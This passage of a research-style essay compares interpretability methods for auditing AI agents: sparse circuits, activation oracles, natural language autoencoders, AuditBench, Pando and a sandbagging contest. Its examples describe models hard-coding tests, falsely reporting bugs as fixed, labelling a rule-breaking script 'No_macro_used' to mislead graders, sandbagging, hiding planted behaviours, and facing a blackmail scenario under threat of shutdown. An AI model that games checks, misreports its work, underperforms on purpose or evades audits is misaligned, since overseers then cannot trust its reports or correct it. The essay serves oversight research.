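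"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" describes a search for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple coding tasks in models whose weights are mostly zero. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, decides whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. One neuron detects the opening quotation mark and another records its type. An attention head then uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and the second's to copy its type. Unlike an attribution graph, this account explains how the model found what it copied. The model could still do a task when everything outside the circuit was replaced with average values, but did much worse when the circuit was removed.

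Researchers used another circuit to correctly predict a failure. To tell whether a list is nested inside another, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text, so a long list should dilute the signal. When the researchers tried long lists, the model closed them wrongly. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. The correct prediction is good evidence that the explanation captures something real, because the researchers had not used the long lists to find the circuit.

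A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can each be explained on their own. This is not true of ordinary models.

These models are very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. Keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult, and the team took about a day to interpret each circuit by hand. To study an existing model, the team trained a sparse one alongside it, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. The results are preliminary. If bridges work at scale, an overseer could keep using the capable coding agent and study its sparse counterpart, but would again be relying on a substitute for the model actually in use.

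### Can a huge model have a short explanation?

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for understanding models in detail. He writes that developers grow models more than they build them, so nobody designed the mechanisms inside. Outward behaviour is unreliable evidence about deception, since a deceptive model would try to look honest. Amodei wants a "brain scan" that would probably reveal a wide range of problems, including a tendency to lie, and he sees circuits as a large step towards it. At the time, he bet that such a scan would arrive within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

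Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott replied a month later in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They mainly argue that any explanation of a leading model short enough for a person to grasp must leave things out, and that these will tend to be the rare cases where danger often lies. The model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can grasp perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, developers could presumably build a far smaller model that did the same. They also note that DeepMind researchers spent months on one circuit in a 70-billion-parameter model, and the parts they found worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

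Hendrycks and Hiscott propose studying models the way meteorologists study weather, through large-scale patterns instead of individual molecules. They favour representation engineering, which finds and adjusts patterns of activity across many neurons.

The argument about length is strong against a complete explanation of a model, but an investigator may need to explain only one token, and the graph for one token can be short. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, and a pruned version with 55 nodes scored 0.70. A score of 1 would mean that features, rather than errors or discarded nodes, accounted for all the important inputs. The objection about rare cases still applies here, because the missing part could contain the step that matters.

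Lindsey and colleagues had already replied to the proposal for higher-level study. They regard higher-level methods as complementary, but a probe can only test a hypothesis that somebody has already thought of, and they expect the right hypotheses to become harder to think of as models become more capable. Their graphs revealed mechanisms they had not expected. For instance, Claude 3.5 Haiku often activated features for possible final words, such as "rabbit", before writing the second line of a rhyming couplet, and then wrote the line to lead to one of them. When the method works, the overall picture is usually clear within one or two hours, not counting validation.

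Higher-level patterns have their own problems, as shown by the probes that tracked obedience instead of honesty. The work on weight-sparse models supports both sides. It produced circuits that people can understand and use to make predictions, but the models were less capable, roughly as one would expect from the argument about length.

Hendrycks and Hiscott seem right that nobody should rely on circuits to certify a large model as safe. Lindsey and colleagues wrote in 2025 that failing to find problems with their method would be only very modest evidence that there were none. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still consider it unclear whether current mechanistic methods are adequate for the important failures that other methods miss. But Hendrycks and Hiscott are too harsh in calling the returns "roughly nonexistent", given the hint and hidden-goal cases.

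### A poor alarm, a possible aid after an incident

A person can't trace circuits for every run. If an agent completes 2,000 runs a day and each needs one graph that takes an hour to read, the overseer would need 250 people working eight-hour days. A continuous monitor would have to read the graphs automatically.

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) made a graph for each step of Llama 3.1 8B's written reasoning and summarised it in numbers, such as how many features were active and how densely they were connected. A classifier then used those numbers to predict whether the step was correct.

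| Task | AUROC, graph classifier | AUROC, best other method | AUROC, linear probe | Correct steps flagged when catching 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 37% |
| School maths word problems | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 80% |

The graphs contained information missed by simpler methods, including an ordinary probe on the average activation. But the method would raise more false alarms than reviewers could handle, and the signs of error differed between kinds of task. Zhao and colleagues say it needs too much computation for practical use. They tested for mistakes, and nobody knows whether lies leave a similar trace. An overseer therefore has little reason to choose this method as a running monitor for the coding agent.

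The effort of tracing circuits matters less after an incident, because the investigator has one run and a few important tokens to study, and can spend days on them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists attribution graphs among the "practical tools for investigating model behavior" used in the model's alignment assessment. Outsiders can also trace circuits in some open-weight models. According to Neuronpedia, researchers from five organisations have replicated and extended the method. The free library *circuit-tracer*, available on PyPI, builds the graphs, displays them and runs interventions, but it needs a transcoder trained for the model in question.

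For the leap-year agent, an investigator should start with an experiment that doesn't require looking inside the model. They could change the test file to expect a wrong number of days and rerun the agent. If the patch contains the wrong number, the agent is copying from the test, and a graph of how the model produced the number would add little. It would be more useful to trace the word "fixed" in the agent's report. The investigator could replay the transcript up to that word, trace it, and compare the result with a trace of the same word from a run where the agent really had fixed the bug. If a feature for "works only on the tested dates" were active only in the bad run, they could suppress it and see whether the report changed.

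Even this may fail on a real transcript, because it is far longer than the prompts in the published cases and the agent's choice of what to attend to may be the crucial step. Circuit tracing also has to reveal more than an investigator would learn by questioning the model. *Pando* makes this comparison for several white-box tools, including circuit tracing. A path that survives interventions in the original model can support an explanation of the incident, but failing to find a suspicious path in the graph does not rule out misbehavior by the agent.

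## Translating activations into sentences

An attribution graph can take a trained investigator hours to read, and a feature is hard to interpret until somebody has labelled it. Several groups have tried to avoid this work by training a language model to take an activation as input and describe it in English. An overseer could give such a model the leap-year agent's activation at the word "fixed" and get back a few sentences. Like a probe, this method works directly from activations. Anyone can read the sentences it produces, but it is much harder to tell whether they are true.

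### Putting questions to an activation

An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study that answers questions about that model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, give the oracle a prompt with placeholder tokens followed by a question. After the oracle's second layer, they add the activation v to the residual stream h at each placeholder, rescaled to match h in length:

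h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The oracles were trained on about a million examples of three kinds. Some are questions about instructions the target model had received, such as what tone to take. Others are yes-or-no questions about the text, such as whether a film review is positive. In the rest, the oracle has to produce the words just before or after the activation, which requires no labels.

The hardest tests used models with secrets. One set of models plays a version of Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. On two of the three kinds of secret tested, it matched or beat the best black-box method, which only requires writing "The secret is" at the start of the user's message and letting the model continue.

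Oracles often guess wrong, and they weren't trained to express doubt. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) suggests asking the same question ten times and keeping an answer only if at least eight of the ten agree. On the secret-word task, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but gave an answer in only 19.4% of cases. Agreement doesn't guarantee that an answer is correct, since an oracle can make the same mistake every time.

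An oracle can also answer correctly without revealing anything new, because it may recover the surrounding text from the activation and answer as any reader of that text would. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that a model given only the input text matched or beat methods that verbalize activations on a common set of tests. The secret-word models avoid this problem because the word never appears in the text. However, in AuditBench, a larger collection of models with hidden behaviours, black-box tools did better than oracles.

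### From an activation to a description and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, describes activations without labels or questions, so an overseer doesn't have to know what to ask, as they would with an oracle. It consists of two further copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation into a description, and the reconstructor turns the description back into an activation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train the two together so that the rebuilt activation is as close as possible to the original.

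If h is the original activation, scaled to length 1, z is the verbaliser's description and R(z) is the reconstructor's output, the loss is the average squared distance

L = E ‖h − R(z)‖²

The researchers report the fraction of variance explained, which compares this loss with what they would get by guessing the average activation h̄ every time:

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

If guessing the average gives a loss of 0.5 and the reconstructor achieves 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

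Training begins with a warm start because an untrained verbaliser has never received an activation as input and writes nonsense. The researchers cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be "thinking about" there. The answers were in practice summaries of the text. The verbaliser learned to produce each summary from the activation at the cut-off point, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

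Reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. For each activation, the verbaliser writes several descriptions, and training makes those with a lower reconstruction error more likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression. A penalty keeps the verbaliser close to its starting point.

The loss doesn't require the description to be true, or even to be in English. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, which suggests that the two models did not develop a private code. The verbaliser sometimes quotes the input, but it can't copy all of it, because a description has fewer than 500 tokens and the training texts were longer.

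### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to repeat Lindsey and colleagues' rhyming-couplet experiment on Claude Opus 4.6. Given the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA's description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit.

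The researchers then edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited versions into two activations. The difference between them, Δ, is a direction from the rabbit plan towards a mouse plan. They added it to the model's real activation at the line break, with a strength α:

h → h + α ‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

After the edit, the model wrote lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The edit worked only about half the time. At strengths of 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, but fewer than 80% ended in "mouse" or "house". One completion ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

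This is evidence that the description captured something the model was using. But a direction made from a text full of mice might make the word "mouse" more likely, whatever the model had planned. Another experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and added the resulting direction at one token of the prompt. This made odd answers more common, and the effect was larger than with a random direction. But the model's behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

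### Recognising a test without writing so

An NLA can also pick up signs of evaluation awareness that a model never writes down. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which the model could use for blackmail. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer and wrote nothing about being tested, but the NLA's description of the model's activations included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

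To measure how often this happens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated descriptions for 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript. A language model judge flagged the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. The method flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those 10, the model never wrote that it was being tested.

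Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the NLA's output showed signs of evaluation awareness in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions during coding, and on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a public coding benchmark. The rate was below 1% in real claude.ai conversations that users had agreed to let Anthropic train on. In real use of Claude Code, the method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts, both about designing evaluations.

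These rates depend on the number of tokens sampled. If one description in 1,000 mentioned a test by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, sampling 50 descriptions per transcript would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts. Sampling can also miss real awareness. On the blackmail test, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than the model's own words did, apparently because the 50 sampled tokens rarely fell where those words expressed suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the rates only to compare conditions.

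They also tested whether the rates changed as expected. Adding a direction for "this is a test" to the model's activations raised the rate on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate. Rewriting prompts to look more like real requests lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations, though several of the differences were too small to distinguish from noise.

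The results make it likely that the activations contain information about being tested, but they are weaker evidence that the model itself had concluded it was being tested. The verbaliser is a copy of the same model, so if an activation encodes a typical benchmark question, the verbaliser may recognise the benchmark on its own. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that the verbaliser could in principle infer more than the activation contains, but they think it is less likely to do so than a model that rereads the whole transcript.

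### Audits with and without NLAs

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave NLAs to automated investigators, which were agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that could question a target model and use various tools. The target was a version of the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models. An agent succeeded if it found the common cause of the target's odd habits. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools.

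In a typical success, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA over the response and found mentions of known reward-model biases in its descriptions. The NLA's own training texts included none of the documents about those biases, although its two models started as copies of the target, which had been trained on them. This gives the NLA an advantage over the earlier audits that relied on searching the training data, because a developer may not know which data caused a problem.

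Still, at least 85% of the audits failed. If each audit has a 13% chance of success and the audits are independent, ten would give a 75% chance of at least one success, but a person would then have to recognise the right report among ten. Agents did not find significantly more odd habits with NLAs. Explanations from an NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the target model mentioned individual biases but not reward models. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle, which the researchers chose because earlier work had found the relevant feature there. An overseer with an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.

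### Confabulation

NLA descriptions often contain false details, which researchers call confabulation. One description of the carrot couplet quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which is not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims against the input text and found that broad themes were right more often than details. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, give the figures as 64% for themes, 28% for named entities and 24% for details. The false claims were usually still related to the subject.

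Fraser-Taliente and colleagues follow a few rules when they read descriptions:

- Trust themes more than specific details.
- Trust a claim more if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, since recurring claims were more often true.
- Check any claim about the text against the text.
- Treat claims about the model's thinking as hypotheses, and test them with another method.

They applied these rules when Opus 4.6 misreported a tool's result. The model had to use a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. It told the user 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. An attribution graph supported part of this account by showing that the model had worked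 out the answer before it called the tool and relied more on that answer than on the tool's.

The researchers could measure accuracy only for claims about the text, so nobody knows whether recurring claims about a model's intentions are also more reliable. They may not be, because a verbaliser that tends to mention deception would repeat the claim at neighbouring tokens even when it was false.

Smaller NLAs do worse. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open-weight models. The source text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims in their descriptions. Yet another language model, given only the description, could pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that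 the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, but when Lek and colleagues trained three NLAs, the rate rose as reconstruction improved.

Zhang and Turner showed that reconstruction depends little on whether an NLA's claims are true. They trained one NLA on Qwen2.5-7B in the usual way and another using false statements that Claude wrote about each text for the warm start. A judge then scored how many of each NLA's claims were plausible, meaning true of the text.

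| Warm start | FVE after warm start | FVE after reinforcement learning | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second NLA rebuilt activations almost as well as the first, even though over 99% of its claims were implausible. This may be because Claude still quoted the last word of each text correctly, and the part of a description about the last token matters most for reconstruction. Another possible reason is that the false statements varied with the text in ways the reconstructor could learn. Training did remove useless content, such as a sentence about destroying Carthage that Zhang and Turner added to every summary, which vanished within 100 training steps. These results come from a small, older model and a small training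 set.

Lek and colleagues found a related flaw in the loss, which can fail to reward a true and informative statement. For activations of length 1, the lowest possible loss after reading a description z is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

where μ(z) is the average of all the activations that fit the description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. The description "horizontal" rules out half of the options. But left and right average to zero, as do all four directions, so the loss is 2 either way and the verbaliser gains nothing by writing "horizontal". Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well. If the copy lies between right and up, "horizontal" settles which one it was. On three models, this kept much of the gain in useful information and limited the growth in false claims.

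A more direct remedy is to reward accuracy. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a language model as a judge to reward true claims about the text and penalise false ones. Applying this reward throughout training made the descriptions vague, but applying it only for the last 50 steps made the claims substantially more accurate without much vagueness. This reward cannot directly correct claims about what the model being studied intends, because the judge has nothing to check them against.

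### Telling a true description from a false one

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstructing an activation from its description tests only whether the description contains enough information to identify the activation. A description can pass this test and still be wrong about what the activation does. They compare this to unfaithful written reasoning.

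Denamganaï tested the distinction in October 2026 on one released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The reconstructor replaced a human monitor, who would have been too slow for so many comparisons. It turned each candidate description into an activation, and the description whose activation was closer to the real one was chosen. This should favour the NLA, because the reconstructor was trained alongside the verbaliser and the comparison uses the real activation, which a human monitor never sees.

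Denamganaï first compared the NLA's description of each of 40 conversations with descriptions of eight other conversations. The right description won all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then had another model change a single claim in the right description, for example replacing "trademark" with "copyright" in an account of a question about trademark compliance. The original beat these altered versions only 60.2% of the time, where chance is 50%.

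That figure comes from 35 conversations, and its 95% interval runs from 47% to 73%. This is enough to show that the reconstructor does not reliably reject a false claim, but not whether it does better than chance. Replacing one claim with a false one increased the reconstruction error by 0.06 degrees on average, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees. Substituting the description of another conversation increased it by almost 24 degrees. A training signal based on reconstruction would therefore barely penalize the false claim.

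The test also depends on the NLA's original description being true. This is doubtful, since Lek and colleagues found that 93% of the claims from Anthropic's NLA for the same model lacked support in the text or contradicted it. If the original claim was a confabulation, replacing it with another would not make the description less true, so the result should be near chance. The test also does not measure how well NLAs describe a model's plans or beliefs, since all the altered claims were about the conversation.

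### Reading the word "fixed"

Bazzani and Mossing ran some tests that come closer to the leap-year case. They gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that it could not complete because a tool was broken, and kept the runs in which it invented the missing fact without admitting it. Some NLA descriptions of the invented passage contained phrases such as "mock license records". On honest runs, a judge wrongly found signs of invention about 1% of the time. Averaging the activations over several tokens made the signs easier to find, until the average covered more tokens than the invented passage. The results varied too much between training runs to compare different NLA designs.

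In another test, they asked whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, which depends on what the model would have done without the hint. Scores on this test stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to the NLA helped. Other scores fell with longer training even as reconstruction kept improving, so a developer shouldn't choose an NLA by its FVE alone.

During the training of Claude Mythos Preview, an NLA produced the kind of description that would be useful in the leap-year case. The model had instructions not to use macros in a script, but it used one and added a variable named "No_macro_used" set to "True". A reader could see from the script that this was false. The NLA's descriptions also suggested a possible motive, which was to mislead whoever graded the task.

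An NLA takes too much compute to run on every activation. It writes about 500 tokens per activation, so describing the activation at every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take five million tokens. If the coding agent completes 2,000 runs a day, describing only the activation at "fixed" in each run would be much more practical, at one million tokens a day. But the blackmail test showed that a sample of tokens can easily miss important information.

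An investigator examining a suspicious run could generate several descriptions for each token of the sentence "The leap-year bug is now fixed" and look for a recurring theme, such as a patch that works only for the listed dates. They should do the same for runs in which the agent read the same test file and really fixed the bug. If the theme appears there too, the NLA is probably describing the test file rather than what the agent believes about its patch.

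## Testing the levels against each other on the same models

Most of the results so far cover one level at a time, each measured on different models and tasks. An overseer can't rank two methods by comparing a probe's AUROC on role-played lies with the success rate of audits that use an NLA, because the two numbers have no common scale. Ranking methods requires testing them on the same models.

### What a fair test needs

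Suppose two investigators examine the leap-year agent. Both can talk to it, and one also has a dictionary of its features. If only that investigator discovers the special-casing, the dictionary may be the reason, but showing this requires ruling out other explanations.

The investigator with the feature dictionary and the one without it must study the same agent, and whoever runs the test must know what is wrong with that agent. Both investigators must put in similar effort. If one spends a week on features and the other spends ten minutes chatting with the agent, the result will mostly reflect the difference in time spent. The investigator without the dictionary must question the agent skilfully, because otherwise the dictionary may only be making up for poor questions (the elicitation confounder). The agent must not confess when asked or show the fault in every reply, or any method will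 find it. The test should also include honest agents, because without them an investigator could succeed by accusing every agent.

Three studies published between December 2025 and April 2026 come closest to this, though none meets every condition. They test investigations of a model, not alarms that have to sort thousands of runs a day.

### AuditBench

In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues planted one of 14 hidden behaviours in each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. One behaviour closely resembles the leap-year agent's. When given an impossible programming problem, the model hard-codes the test cases and presents the result as a complete solution. Other behaviours include flattering the user and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

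The researchers planted each behaviour by training some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many of the models then confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. They trained some to imitate answers that gave nothing away, and others in the same way but with a penalty for confessing. This made four combinations of training for each of the 14 behaviours, or 56 models in total.

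The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025. By default, it could only set the target's system prompt and chat with the target. Twelve other set-ups each added one tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent submitted ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. Each set-up had 16 runs per model.

Three of the black-box tools change how the agent samples text. Text completion has the target continue raw text outside any chat, prefilling lets the agent write the first words of the target's reply, and user sampling has the target write the user's message instead of its own reply. Each tool also has a batch version, in which a helper model writes up to 100 varied prompts at once.

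| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, prefilling or user sampling, one prompt at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Text completion in batches | 58.0% |
| User sampling in batches | 53.2% |
| Prefilling in batches | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

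The five white-box tools were activation oracles, an SAE, the logit lens and two kinds of steering. The logit lens applies the unembedding to a middle layer's activations to show which tokens score highest there. Steering adds a direction to the activations to change the model's replies. How much these tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the target model.

| How researchers planted the behaviour | How they trained against confession | Average effect of the white-box tools |
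|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Imitation | Changed by less than 1 point |
| Documents | Imitation and penalties | Fell by 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Imitation and penalties | Fell by 3.8 points |

The average in the first row includes honesty steering, which scored about 11 points below ordinary chat on those models, so the other four white-box tools must have averaged about 51%. That is a real improvement, but text completion in batches reached 86.6% on the same models.

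The 58.0% overall success rate of the winning tool, text completion in batches, also comes mostly from the document-trained models. It succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of these models, which make up half the collection. That implies a rate of only about 31% on models trained on conversations. A model trained on documents about its own fault probably reproduces some of that material when it continues raw text, and few faults that arise in ordinary training would come with such documents. On the hardest group, in the last row of the table, nine of the 12 tools did worse than ordinary chat and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points.

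The effort wasn't equal either. A batch tool accepted a hint about what to try, and the helper model's writing didn't count towards the agent's 25,000 tokens. The SAE, oracle and logit-lens tools accepted no instructions and returned readings from the same 50 general prompts every time, so an agent that suspected cheating at programming couldn't use them on a programming task. AuditBench therefore compares specific implementations of these tools, and a better interface to the same features might do better.

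Two other choices make every tool's success rate look better than it should. An overseer who received ten guesses would still have to find out which was right. Every model in AuditBench also has a planted behaviour, so the test doesn't measure how often an investigator would wrongly flag a harmless model.

Black-box tools can also fail completely when a behaviour rarely appears. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), five such techniques never detected a model's hidden loyalty unless the auditor knew who the model was loyal to.

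### Why useful evidence often didn't help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigating agent. They passed a tool's output straight to a model and asked for ten guesses, or had a judge given the answer look for strong evidence in the output. Some tools did well in these tests but did not help the agent, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

One reason is that agents often used their tools poorly or not at all. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never called it. Agents with prefilling often chose opening words that the target would probably have written anyway. Much of the batch versions' advantage comes from taking these decisions away from the agent.

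Noisy tools also distracted agents from asking questions that would have worked. With Petri's transcripts, agents identified the model that gives in to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone. But they found the animal-welfare behaviour in only 37 of 64 runs, down from 60 with chat alone, because they relied on the transcripts and questioned the target about a third as often. Steering towards honesty had a worse effect, because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agents spent their time investigating those.

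In other cases, the agents had good evidence but drew no conclusion from it. On the model that hard-codes test cases, the SAE produced features with labels such as "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". The agents responded with general questions about puzzles and coding, and didn't check how the model handled tests. An overseer of the leap-year agent could easily miss such a clue too, since a feature about test formats is normal in a coding agent.

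The SAE did help with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. On one version of that model, agents found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and 8 of 16 with the SAE, whose features pointed to AI governance and criticism of governments. On the same model, agents succeeded 14 times with activation oracles and 15 times each with batched prefilling and text completion.

Some of the gap may close as investigators improve, since stronger agents than Haiku 4.5 now exist. Better construction can matter just as much. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, rebuilt honesty steering, the worst tool in AuditBench. The original took its direction from one pair of honest and deceptive replies and added it at every token. Herbster and colleagues learned theirs from 50 scenarios in which a model has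 to report its own failure, and they steer only tokens that look dishonest. If ρ is a token's reading along the honesty direction v and m is the boundary between honest and dishonest examples, one of their methods changes the activation h only when ρ is below m:

h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v

With m = 1 and α = 1, a token with a reading of 0.4 moves to 1.6, its mirror image across the boundary, while a token with a reading of 1.2 doesn't change. This steering doubled the rate at which investigators found hidden behaviours in AuditBench's document-trained models. Those models are the easier half of the collection, but the result still shows that a low score in AuditBench may reflect the particular version of a tool more than the level that the tool reads.

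### Pando

AuditBench requires a judge to decide whether a guess matches a behaviour when both are written in English. In *Pando*, Zhong and colleagues instead used models whose decision rules are known exactly. They fine-tuned 720 copies of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. Each copy follows its own rule, which uses between one and four of the facts. A third of the copies learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned to give a false explanation based on other facts, and a third learned no explanation.

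An investigator sees ten of a model's decisions and one tool's output on those ten cases. GPT-5.1 then proposes a rule, and GPT-4.1 applies it to 90 new cases. Only the tool's output differs between methods, so the effort spent on each is much closer to equal than in AuditBench. The table gives the percentage of new decisions predicted correctly, with a margin of error of about two points.

| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation | False explanation | True explanation |
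|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 75.0 | 73.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 73.1 | 81.8 |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9 | 77.6 | 75.8 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 75.5 | 72.8 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 74.9 | 72.0 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 75.5 | 70.7 |

When a model explains itself truthfully, asking it is the best method. When it gives a false explanation or none, gradient attribution and a related method, relevance patching, add roughly 3 to 5 points. The logit lens, SAEs and circuit tracing give no reliable benefit in any column.

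Gradient attribution estimates how much the decision would change if part of the input changed slightly. Let Δ be the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", and let eⱼ be the embedding of token j. The importance of a fact is the total sensitivity of Δ to the tokens that state it:

importance = Σⱼ ‖∂Δ/∂eⱼ‖, with j running over the fact's tokens

If a small change to the mileage moves Δ a lot and a small change to the colour barely moves it, the rule probably uses mileage and not colour.

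A program with no access to the internals did almost as well. It searched for decision trees that fitted the ten known decisions and combined their votes on each new case, which gave 77.1% accuracy with no explanation and 78.5% with a false one. Its advantage was the assumption that the hidden rule was a decision tree. Knowing what kind of answer to expect therefore helped about as much as having gradients. An overseer who has seen agents special-case tests before has some knowledge of this kind.

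Accuracy understates what relevance patching revealed. Zhong and colleagues also scored how well each investigator named the facts in the rule, using F1, which penalises both missing facts and wrong ones. When the model gave no explanation, relevance patching raised F1 from 61.6% to 78.4%. Investigators often knew which facts mattered but couldn't work out the thresholds, such as the exact mileage at which the answer changed. The tool also helped more when evidence was scarce. With three known decisions instead of ten, it raised accuracy by about ten points compared with having no tool, provided the model gave no true explanation.

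### Reading the task instead of the decision

Zhong and colleagues explain the failures by examining what makes each tool's scores vary. For the car-buying models, they used each tool to score the importance of five facts. They then measured how much of the variation in scores depended on which fact was being scored, and how much more they could explain by knowing whether the model's rule used that fact.

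| Tool | Variation due to which fact it is | Further variation due to being in the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3% | 56% |
| Gradient attribution | 5% | 19% |
| Logit lens | 47% | 2% |
| SAE features, two ways of scoring | 10% and 33% | 2% and 0.2% |

The logit lens, for instance, might give colour a high score in every model, whether or not the model's decision depended on colour. It detects what the task contains, and only gradients reveal much about what decides the answer. A third SAE method, which ranked features by their gradients, didn't favour particular facts but still revealed almost nothing about the rule. This breakdown doesn't include circuit tracing, which is supposed to follow the computation, so its failure needs a separate explanation.

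In the leap-year agent, a feature for "expected test value" could likewise be active only because the task contains such values. An overseer would learn more by using gradients to estimate how strongly the constants in the patch depend on the expected values, or by changing the test file and rerunning the agent.

Zhong and colleagues also had a coding agent try to improve on these methods. It tested 78 variants in about 25 hours and gained one or two points over relevance patching. These gains came mostly from combining known methods and checking candidate rules, and the agent found no new kind of signal inside the models.

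### A contest over sandbagging

*Pando* and AuditBench have no harmless models, but the UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* has three, two of them with distracting habits. The red team prepared these alongside two sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak. Cedar deliberately underperformed on many tasks, and Oak on a single cybersecurity task. The blue team had 160 person-hours to identify which of the five models were sandbagging, without being able to train them. The harmless models caused most of the blue team's difficulties.

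The team judged only Oak correctly. It was over 90% confident that each harmless model was sandbagging, and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The rules rewarded high confidence, so these figures are probably exaggerated. One of the harmless models, Yew, was a copy of the small model the team used as its trusted reference, with extra layers that did nothing. The team expected a larger model to be more capable, so it mistook Yew's ordinary errors for deliberate ones.

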